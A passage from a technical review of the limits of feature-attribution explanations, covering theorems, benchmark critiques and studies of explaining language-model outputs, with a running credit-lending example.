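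Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature near this case, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and then accepts or rejects the null hypothesis, perhaps with the help of a coin. Two numbers measure success:

- Specificity: the chance of accepting the null hypothesis when it is true, for whichever model makes this chance lowest.
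- Sensitivity: the chance of rejecting it when the alternative is true, again for the least favourable model.

A perfect test has a value of 1 for both. The theorem says that, for any way of using the scores,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The user sees the same score for models A and B, so has the same chance, r, of rejecting the null hypothesis for both. Specificity can't exceed 1 − r, because the null hypothesis is true of A, and sensitivity can't exceed r, because the alternative is true of B. Their sum is therefore at most 1. The harder part of the proof is showing that such a pair exists for any case, any feature and any two kinds of behaviour the user wants to tell apart.

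The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the case, and the baseline must include some values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, though one training record outside that range is enough. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to follow a given pattern near the case and then continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, but linear models can't because their slopes are the same everywhere. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

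The same theorem shows that the scores can't establish whether a model responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of survival. The scores alone couldn't support that conclusion, though the theorem doesn't show that it was false.

Gradients work better for this task. For small enough changes, they can be used to distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one without error, but this isn't guaranteed for a change as large as paying off a credit card.

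### Tests on eight datasets

A model trained on real data might be easier to explain than the ones in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one of credit applications, and three image datasets. For 20 test cases from each dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the attribution scores predicted the direction of the change, and whether the features with large scores were the ones that affected the output most.

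SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum rather than its average, though a user could not have known this from the method itself.

These tests make it harder to dismiss the theorem as applying only to strange models that nobody would train. The image tests were hard, because changing a single pixel seldom changes a prediction much. The tests also measure the effects of small changes, which SHAP isn't designed to do. Its poor results are therefore not a flaw in the method, but people are still wrong to use it to give advice about small changes.

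### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by running the model on altered cases, as Felten suggested. They also calculate how many runs are enough to find out whether a model responds to a feature. Let δ be how far the feature may move, ε the smallest change in output that counts, and L the steepest rate at which the output can change. A test that tries n random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real response with probability

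1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a probability of 92%. At five runs per feature, the lender could test all 23 of the homeowner's features separately with 115 runs. Moving features together takes many more runs, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that moving ten features together takes about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

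The formula works only if L is known. Without a limit on steepness, a model could behave oddly between any two tested values, as the reader who replied to Felten objected. Boosted trees have no such limit, but when only one feature changes, their output can jump only at that feature's cutoffs. A lender can list those cutoffs and test one value in each gap, which gives a complete answer for that feature with the others held fixed.

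### What an explanation rules out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) starts from what the recipient already knows. Suppose the homeowner knows only that the lender uses a decision tree. The risk score of 0.31 rules out every tree that would have given a different score. A list of SHAP scores then rules out the remaining trees that would have produced a different list. The paper calls an explanation informative if this second step narrows down how the model might treat other people.

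More exactly, the explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample of other cases, there is some chance that it rules out any of the combinations of outputs that the remaining models could give those cases. This is a low standard, because ruling out one combination is enough.

How much the homeowner can learn from a gradient depends on what they already know about the model. If they know that it is linear, one output and one gradient determine it completely. But if the model might also have wiggles too small to affect any prediction noticeably, the gradient at one point could be almost anything, so the homeowner can't use it to infer anything about other cases.

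Similar results hold for several popular methods. One, called anchors, explains a decision with a rule that covers the case, such as "no missed payments and income above $40,000", and reports how often people who fit the rule get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | There are limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
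| SHAP, marginal version | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | The model is a tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Any counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the function has a known maximum steepness and the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |
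| Nearest counterfactual | Not applicable | The model belongs to any of the types in the row above |

An anchor without exceptions is also informative for trees of any depth, because it settles the decision for everyone who fits the rule.

SHAP's failure is the most surprising, since its scores draw on the whole population. Marginal SHAP scores depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If every feature varies continuously, a randomly chosen person almost never shares a value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each such person in a tiny leaf and give them any output without changing its outputs for the cases that SHAP uses, then adjust other outputs to keep the average the same. A tree with at most K levels has no more than 2ᴷ leaves, so it can do this for only a limited number of people.

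The proof doesn't apply directly to the homeowner's data, because many of the features are whole numbers and thousands of people may have the same number of recent credit inquiries. Günther and colleagues studied a closer case, models that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid, and found that SHAP is informative for them except when two features are perfectly correlated. In that case, changing the model's outputs for feature combinations that no real person has can change its marginal SHAP scores without changing any real prediction.

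A counterfactual that isn't the nearest is "uninformative" only about other applications. It reveals the decision for one altered application, which is useful to an applicant who can match it exactly, but it guarantees nothing about others, even very similar ones. The nearest counterfactual reveals more, because every smaller change must leave the decision as it is, though most search methods aren't guaranteed to find it.

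The negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations. If the model might be an arbitrarily deep tree, a thousand refused applicants who pooled their SHAP scores couldn't safely rule out any pattern of treatment for other people. They might still find some patterns more likely than others, but the framework doesn't measure this.

A lender can make an explanation more useful by adding facts about the model, such as that its tree has at most five levels, or that a $100 change in income never moves the risk estimate by more than one percentage point. Günther and colleagues consider such information necessary for a reliable explanation of a complex model, but not sufficient, because their theorems don't establish how much an informative explanation reveals.

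### Checking explanations from outside

All these results assume that the lender reports its explanations honestly. Applicants who doubt this could pool the decisions and explanations they received and look for inconsistencies. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many cases such an audit would need if the auditors couldn't run the model themselves.

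Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a local explanation as a simple rule together with the region where it is supposed to hold. For example, a lender might say that among applicants similar to this one, the decision depends only on missed payments. An auditor can check that claim by looking at the decisions for other people in the region, so the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region contains one person in 10,000, finding 30 people to check it takes about 300,000 cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that in the worst case, combining a little evidence from each of many regions doesn't help enough.

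The region a local explanation covers can become extremely small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a dataset on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the population. With 23 features, that is one person in 31 billion. Real credit data are unlikely to look like this. Rules that cover a large share of applicants, possibly including an anchor for a small table, are also much easier to check.

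The theorem doesn't cover SHAP because SHAP's scores don't come with a region or a rule. Without either, it isn't clear what an auditor would compare with the decisions.

An auditor who can run the model doesn't have to wait for similar people to apply, and can test a claim about missed payments by changing them in one application. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only auditors with more access to the model could check the explanations, and that groups of users will never have enough information to do so when the regions are this small. Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations matched the decisions. A lender could still choose accurate explanations that distracted from something worse.

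### Worst cases and models in use

The theorems establish what a method can't guarantee for every model of a given type, but not how often it misleads people about the models that organisations use. Trained models aren't a random sample of everything a neural network could represent. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated an average for one family of simple curves, in which the sign of the score disagreed with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. That is better than guessing, but they chose the family themselves, and the scores may be more or less accurate for credit models.

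The theorems also don't rule out using scores as clues. When LIME highlighted the word "Posting" in the classifier of online posts, the developers could delete the word and see whether the prediction changed. A misleading score would have wasted only a few minutes. Günther and colleagues likewise accept attribution for exploring data and finding bugs, but criticize high-risk uses in which the recipient has to rely on the explanation.

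A lender can always make the same kind of check on its own model, so the theorems don't excuse it from analysing the model. They do undermine the practice of sending applicants a few attribution scores and treating the model as explained. Even for a simple explainable boosting machine, an applicant's SHAP scores show only how far each feature's curve is above or below its average at that applicant's value. If the lender published the curves, the applicant could see how a lower card balance would change the prediction.

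## Experiments that test attribution methods

To check an attribution method on a trained model, someone has to know which features the model really uses, and usually nobody knows. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if people knew what mattered to a model, they wouldn't need to estimate it.

Most experiments that test attribution methods use image models. The method scores every pixel, and software displays the scores as a heatmap. Judging a heatmap by eye is unreliable, because a map that highlights the bird in a photograph may show only where the bird is, while the network may have recognised the picture by its background. Researchers have therefore tested methods by damaging the model, deleting the features that a method ranks highest, and training models to rely on a cue that the researchers planted.

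### Randomising the model

If a heatmap describes what a network has learned, replacing the network's weights with random numbers should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They randomised the weights in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after.

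Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which scores regions of the picture using the last layer that keeps track of position. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

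In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks were no more accurate than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits.

When the researchers ignored the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores, the bird remained visible in the map after several stages of randomisation, but when they kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so the shape of the picture appears in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

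*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes two weaknesses in using this test to rank methods. First, a method that returns random noise gets an excellent score, because two sets of random noise don't resemble each other. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, which raises their score. Second, randomising only the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the patch still can't affect the output, and an accurate map should keep showing that. In one network with connections that skip layers, the outputs before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated.

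Guided Backpropagation also did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring patches and measured how far the prediction fell. But the objection about top layers doesn't apply once every layer is random. If a method's map barely changes even then, the method can't be relied on to show what the network learned. The randomization test is therefore a reasonable way to rule out a method for debugging, but a good score on it is only weak evidence that the method works.

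### Removing features and retraining

Another approach deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how much accuracy the model loses. But the altered pictures look unlike anything in the training data. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour, the accuracy of a network fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the original fall came from the pictures' unfamiliar look rather than from lost information.

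Their solution, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures, five times for each setting.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random deletion. A good method should cause a bigger loss.

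Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and variants on three collections of photographs. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random deletion. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of a picture. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did no better than random deletion.

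Hooker and colleagues used a synthetic dataset with 16 features, four of them informative, to show why retraining helps. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted useless features, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had deleted all 12 useless features and reached the informative ones.

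But the retrained network differs from the one being explained. It may use information that the original ignored, and if two features carry the same information, deleting one may make no difference.

More recent work has undermined ROAR's ranking as well. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023), presented at a 2026 workshop, compares two ways of deleting pixels that use no information about any model. On a collection of bird photographs, networks retrained on images missing a random half of their pixels were 71% accurate, while those retrained on images missing one random rectangle covering half of the picture were 28% accurate. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, whereas a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

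Heatmaps with large solid patches therefore score better on ROAR. Song and colleagues confirmed this by blurring heatmaps before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the model, since it's done without access to the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another kind of smoothing improved it in 74. The results were similar for ROAD, a later test designed to correct some of ROAR's faults. The advantage of solid patches may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues had noticed tended to remove whole objects.

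Song and colleagues also give a proof that applies to tabular data, which can be restated with a credit example. Suppose arrears alone determine who defaults. Half of lenders use a model based on arrears, and the other half use a bad model based on postcode, which is unrelated to default. An accurate explanation of the bad model identifies postcode as the important feature. Deleting postcode leaves the arrears column in place, so a retrained model predicts perfectly and the accurate explanation fails the test. An explanation method that always identified arrears, regardless of the model, would score perfectly.

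In Raskutti and colleagues' terms, ROAR comes closer to measuring whether a feature is statistically informative than whether a model uses it. This makes it the wrong test for a lender that suspects its model has learned a bad rule.

### Planting a false cue

Researchers can know in advance what a correct explanation should show if they train a model on data with a deliberate flaw. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted pictures of birds onto a sky and pictures of dogs onto a bamboo forest. The network they trained was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

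Researchers compared heatmaps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked the whole background and none of the animal. They scored each match by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two best methods under ROAR, scored below 0.08. The researchers also used a second ideal map, which weighted the background by the attribution it received when no animal was present. Against that map, every method scored at least 0.78, and SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored highest, with 0.89 and 0.98. Even with a planted cue, the ranking depends on what researchers count as the right answer.

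The same methods failed to reveal wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each mislabelled picture's heatmap with its heatmap from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. Methods that trace the influence of training records are much better at finding wrong labels, as TracIn's results on mislabelled pictures showed.

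**False alarms.** An attribution method that highlights every conspicuous object will find the conspicuous cues a model uses, but it will also highlight those the model ignores. To test for such false alarms, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of models in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one experiment, they added a hospital's text tag to the X-rays of the youngest children's hands, so that a model predicting bone age could use the tag as a shortcut. They counted a model as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays switched more than 85% of the predictions to the tagged class, and as ignoring it if fewer than 10% switched.

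The table gives the similarity between each method's heatmap and a map that marks only the tag. All the pictures contained the tag. A good method would score high in the "uses" columns and low in the "ignores" columns.

| Method | Hand X-rays, model uses tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dog breeds, model uses tag | Dog breeds, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
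| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The gaps are small. For dog breeds, the gradient's heatmap matched the tag slightly better when the model ignored the tag. Guided Backpropagation had the highest score in every column, as one would expect, because it behaves like an edge detector and a text tag has many edges.

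A planted pattern of stripes gave similar results. When the cue was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it, even though the researchers knew it was there. The researchers also examined heatmaps for pictures without the cue, as an engineer who didn't know what to look for would, and concluded that these showed no clear sign of a problem.

### Information that people can't see

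*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) disputes that last conclusion. It first shows that structural similarity can be a poor measure. In a test with simple shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the answer map, almost as high as the 1.000 for a perfect explanation. Adebayo and colleagues had found values close to zero for unrelated pictures, so scores from different experiments aren't comparable. Comparing models that use a tag with models that ignore it is safer, because the scores come from the same experiment.

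Cardozo and colleagues then replaced the human reader with a second model. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They used 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier to tell from a single heatmap whether a network relied on the cue, then tested it on the other 30 of each. The classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. With lists of influential training examples instead of heatmaps, accuracy rose to 89%, 88% and 80%.

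So the heatmaps did contain information about the cue, including in some pictures where the cue was absent. But the classifier was trained on 70 correctly labelled networks with exactly the same fault. An engineer with one suspicious model doesn't have such a collection, and Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often can't see the differences. In a study of 200 people by Adebayo and colleagues, even participants who had been warned about possible false cues and given SmoothGrad heatmaps didn't reject the faulty model.

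### Disagreement between methods

These tests have not produced agreement on the best method, and the choice of method often changes the explanation. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order.

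Some of this disagreement is harmless. Gradients, occlusion and SHAP gave different numbers for the two-feature credit model because they measure different things. Disagreement becomes a problem when a lender sends an applicant two or three reasons for its decision and the choice of method determines which ones.

Analysts sometimes choose a method for its mathematical properties. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons for a credit refusal with a Shapley method that compares the applicant with an approved profile, because it shares out the effects of features that act together. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows how this choice can affect an applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high card use add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together, while missed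 payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 points each to credit history and card use, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card-use figure alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either of the named items. If that figure were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in others, such as that of the applicant with both a bankruptcy and a court judgment.

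### Disagreement between measures of faithfulness

Shanklin and colleagues use three common measures of faithfulness to show that such measures can also disagree about which explanation is most faithful to a model. A lender therefore may not be able to settle the matter by measuring faithfulness. Below, s(x) is the model's score in favour of the decision, φ is the list of attribution scores, and R is the set of features that the explanation names.

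- **Infidelity** is the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over a chosen set of changes I to the input. It compares the change that the attribution scores predict with the change that actually happens. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** is s(x) minus the score when the model sees only the features in R. If those features are enough to support the decision, little is lost, so lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is s(x) minus the score when the features in R are deleted. If the decision depended on them, a lot is lost, so higher is better.

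Their example has four features, which here can be four adverse facts, A to D, on an applicant's file. With all four present, the risk score is 20. Deleting A, B, C or D alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Three explanations each give every fact a score and name the top two:

| Scores for A, B, C, D | Facts named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
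|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The one in the top row exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one fact, so its infidelity is zero. But A and B by themselves produce a risk score of only 1, because A matters mainly in combination with C and D. For the same reason, deleting C and D leaves a score of 1, so the explanation that names them does best on comprehensiveness. Adding an adverse fact never lowers the risk, so the model isn't especially strange.

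A constructed example proves that such reversals can happen but doesn't show how common they are. Shanklin and colleagues also cite experiments in which measures conflicted on real models, and a 2025 study that judged some of these measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

They argue that the measures differ because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of features leaves that claim unclear. A lender that tells applicants "correcting any one of these would lower your risk score" should test single changes. If it means "these facts were enough to refuse you", it should test sufficiency. A lender that reports a high faithfulness score without naming the measure tells the reader very little, and may have picked the measure that suited it.

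### When attribution works

Attribution methods have worked best in these experiments when the cue was visible and the analyst already suspected it. In that case, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing a picture that contains the cue and computing the heatmap for the category linked to it. A heatmap for another picture or category may not reveal the cue. Because of the false alarms, the analyst also needs to check the result on the model itself.

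Adebayo and colleagues established which of their models relied on the tag by adding it to pictures and counting the predictions that switched. Anyone who suspects a particular cue and can run the model can do the same without a heatmap. Attribution is more useful for suggesting cues to test, and it does this better when the features have recognisable names than when the cue is a faint blur. LIME highlighted the word "Posting", which nobody had suspected, and a reader could see at once that the word had nothing to do with religion.

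This is encouraging for the homeowner's lender, whose 23 features all have names, but it is an argument by analogy because the planted-cue experiments used pictures. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings carry over to other kinds of data. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested tabular data, where gradients and LIME sometimes did better than SHAP.

The lender could test its use of SHAP by adding a made-up column to its records that matches the outcome for most past borrowers. It would retrain the model and confirm with what-if tests that the model now relies on that column. SHAP should then rank the column near the top. Next, the lender would fill the column with random numbers, retrain, and check that the column's SHAP score drops to almost nothing. With boosted trees, the test needs two extra training runs.

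## Explaining the outputs of large language models

A credit model takes a fixed list of named inputs and returns one number, so a lender can test it by changing one value at a time. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes a text of any length and returns another text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

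Suppose the homeowner's lender gives a language model the application, a credit report and the lender's policy, and the model returns "Refuse the loan". Analysts have tried to explain such an answer through the prompt (the text the model receives), the training text, the model's internal features, and the reasons the model gives when asked.

### Why text is harder to analyse than a table

A word's effect depends on the words around it. In "has never missed a payment", deleting "never" reverses the meaning, and deleting "missed" leaves nonsense. A 1,000-word prompt also has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets of words, too many to test. Analysts can reduce the number by removing whole passages instead of single words, since six passages have only 64 subsets.

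Replacing words with blanks or random tokens also creates text unlike any in the model's training data, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The model's output may therefore show how it handles strange input rather than what the missing word contributed. Hooker and colleagues found the same problem with deleted pixels.

The output is also a sequence, so analysts have to choose a number to explain. Usually they hold the response fixed and measure how its probability changes with the input. If the three words of "Refuse the loan" have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the response has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. If removing the credit report cuts only the first probability, to 0.1, the response's probability falls to 0.045. The whole change comes from the word "Refuse", which is a reason to score each token separately.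 *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does this for seven prompts and eight models. Because software often picks tokens partly at random, the paper runs such prompts 500 times and analyses the most frequent response.

This is the probability of one exact wording. Removing a passage might make "Decline the application" more likely than "Refuse the loan" without changing the decision. A lender can avoid this problem by asking for a one-word answer or by counting decisions over many runs.

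### Tracing an answer to passages of the prompt

ContextCite applies LIME's approach to prompts. As *SelfCite* (2025) describes it, the method removes random sets of sentences, measures the probability of the original response each time, and fits a linear model to the results using Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero. The remaining weights show which sentences mattered.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested ContextCite and three other methods on open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On two sets of questions and one of news articles, ContextCite was good at predicting which removals from the context would change the response most, scoring between 0.77 and 0.97, where 1 means a perfect ordering. TokenShapley, which combines Shapley-style scores with a search for similar cases, scored between 0.11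 and 0.56. The test favours ContextCite because its linear model is fitted to the effects of such removals.

The scores are harder to interpret when a passage repeats something the model learned in training. Trinh and colleagues trained each model further on cybersecurity documents, then compared how the methods ranked passages before and after. Each of the 1,987 questions came with six passages, three from those documents and three from documents not used in the extra training. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical and two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.3. The researchers also adapted the methods to guess which passages the model had already learned. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

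Whether such scores are unfaithful, as Trinh and colleagues call them, depends on the question they are used to answer. If the model would give the same answer without a passage, a score near zero correctly describes the effect of removing it. But the passage may still support the answer. For example, a well-known lending rule in the prompt might score zero because the model would apply the rule anyway.

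Passages can also substitute for one another. On the largest model, the passage that a method called TracLLM ranked highest alone restored 86% of the accuracy that all six passages added. Removing it eliminated only 25%, presumably because the others contained some of the same information.

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a classifier to predict whether an answer came from the prompt or from training. When the prompt was irrelevant and the model had already learned the fact, the classifier correctly attributed 92% of answers to training. When either source was enough to produce the answer, it attributed 87% to the prompt, but there is no obvious way to check those labels.

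### Tracing an answer to training text

MAGIC is accurate, but explaining a single output takes more computation than training the model did, so it is impractical for the largest models.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the calculation. They train the model slightly towards the output and slightly away from it, then measure how well it predicts each training text. The texts whose loss changes most get the highest scores. This makes sense because the two gradients in TracIn's formula can swap places, so influence is roughly symmetrical for a small training step. The method did better than earlier ones on measures of influence, but Berdoz and colleagues still call the underlying task "a fundamental open problem".

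Searching the training data for similar text takes much less compute than estimating influence, but the most similar examples may not be the most influential, as Koh and Liang showed with pictures of dogs and fish. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explanation is the distinctive use of influence estimates, since the most influential past examples aren't necessarily the best ones to train on next.

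All these methods need the training data, which many developers don't publish. A lender that trained its own credit model on 10,459 records can run them on that model, but not on a language model it rents from one of those developers.

### Attributing an answer to internal features

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between the prompt and the output. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features respond to recognisable subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that retraining the autoencoder from a different random start produces different features, so the dictionary isn't a unique description of the model.

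In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP identifies the internal features that affect a model's output. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and sentences from film reviews. The test had four steps:

1. Rewrite the activations at one layer as 32,768 features.
2. Train two small models, called probes, to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the features at the last token. One was a logistic regression, which was right 76% of the time, and the other a small neural network, which was right 74% of the time.
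3. Score the features by their effect on each probe's prediction.
4. Increase each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measure how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changes.

The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects. Bold figures remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Probe | Score | Match with size of effect | Match with direction of effect |
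|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SHAP | **0.26** | −0.05 |
| Logistic regression | The probe's own weight | 0.10 | **0.41** |
| Neural network | SHAP | **0.28** | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | **0.28** | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient × difference from baseline | 0.20 | −0.03 |

SHAP only weakly indicated which features mattered and did not reliably indicate whether they made the output more positive or more negative. For the neural network, the three attribution methods agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.42 to 0.80, but an analyst who took that agreement as confirmation would have been misled.

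Xie and Al-Moubayed acknowledge that the scores in their main design describe features at the last token, while the interventions changed features at every token. The table shows a rerun that changed only the last token. In the original version, none of the neural network's correlations was significant. The mismatch had therefore hidden some of the agreement about size, but removing it didn't improve the agreement about direction.

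Another limitation is that the SHAP scores explain the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2's own output. SHAP could therefore describe the probe perfectly and still fail this test if GPT-2 used different features. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here.

The researchers also made 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. When they added a phrase such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, it did so 52% of the time, close to guessing. A low SHAP score is therefore poor evidence that a feature had no effect.

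The study covered only one layer of one old model, on one task. Even its positive results were fragile. When the researchers repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 correlations remained significant after correction. The study can't show how well SHAP works on current models, but it gives a good reason to check any such score by changing the feature, which requires access to the model's weights.

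### Asking the model for its reasons

Anyone can also ask a language model to explain its own answer, but the explanation is more generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. The step-by-step reasoning that many models write before answering may not describe it either. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) proposes treating the reasoning steps like passages of a prompt and estimating which ones affected the answer.

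In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested models' accounts of themselves against their measured behavior. They ran each model several times on a prompt and on an edited version, then asked it separately whether the edit would change its answer. They also asked it how often it would be right and which part of a prompt mattered most.

Raw scores can be misleadingly high. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of a simple rule that uses only the model's overall tendencies. A result of 0 means the model did no better than the rule, and 1 is the maximum. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.147.

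In one test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. Both had predicted that the statement wouldn't change their answer.

Another prompt asked how many hours a 360-piece puzzle would take and told the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Claude Opus 4.7 did not follow that instruction and correctly answered 1 in all five runs. When asked which part of the prompt had most influenced its answer, it chose the instruction. That explanation was plausible but wrong, because removing the instruction changed none of the answers, while removing the request for hours changed all of them, usually to 60.

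Models did better at this type of question overall. Six frontier models picked the most influential of three parts of a prompt about 81% of the time, though a model that always gave the most common answer would also get some of these questions right. Newer models may do better still, and extra training improved the scores of three open models.

If a model had special access to its own workings, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model could. Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage of this kind, and a version of Qwen sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. They recommend treating a model's self-report as a hypothesis to test. For the lender, that means removing from the prompt the fact the model cited, then running it again.

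### Models built to be interpretable

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which in August 2026 described Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that it designed to be easier to explain. They set two conditions for a faithful attribution:

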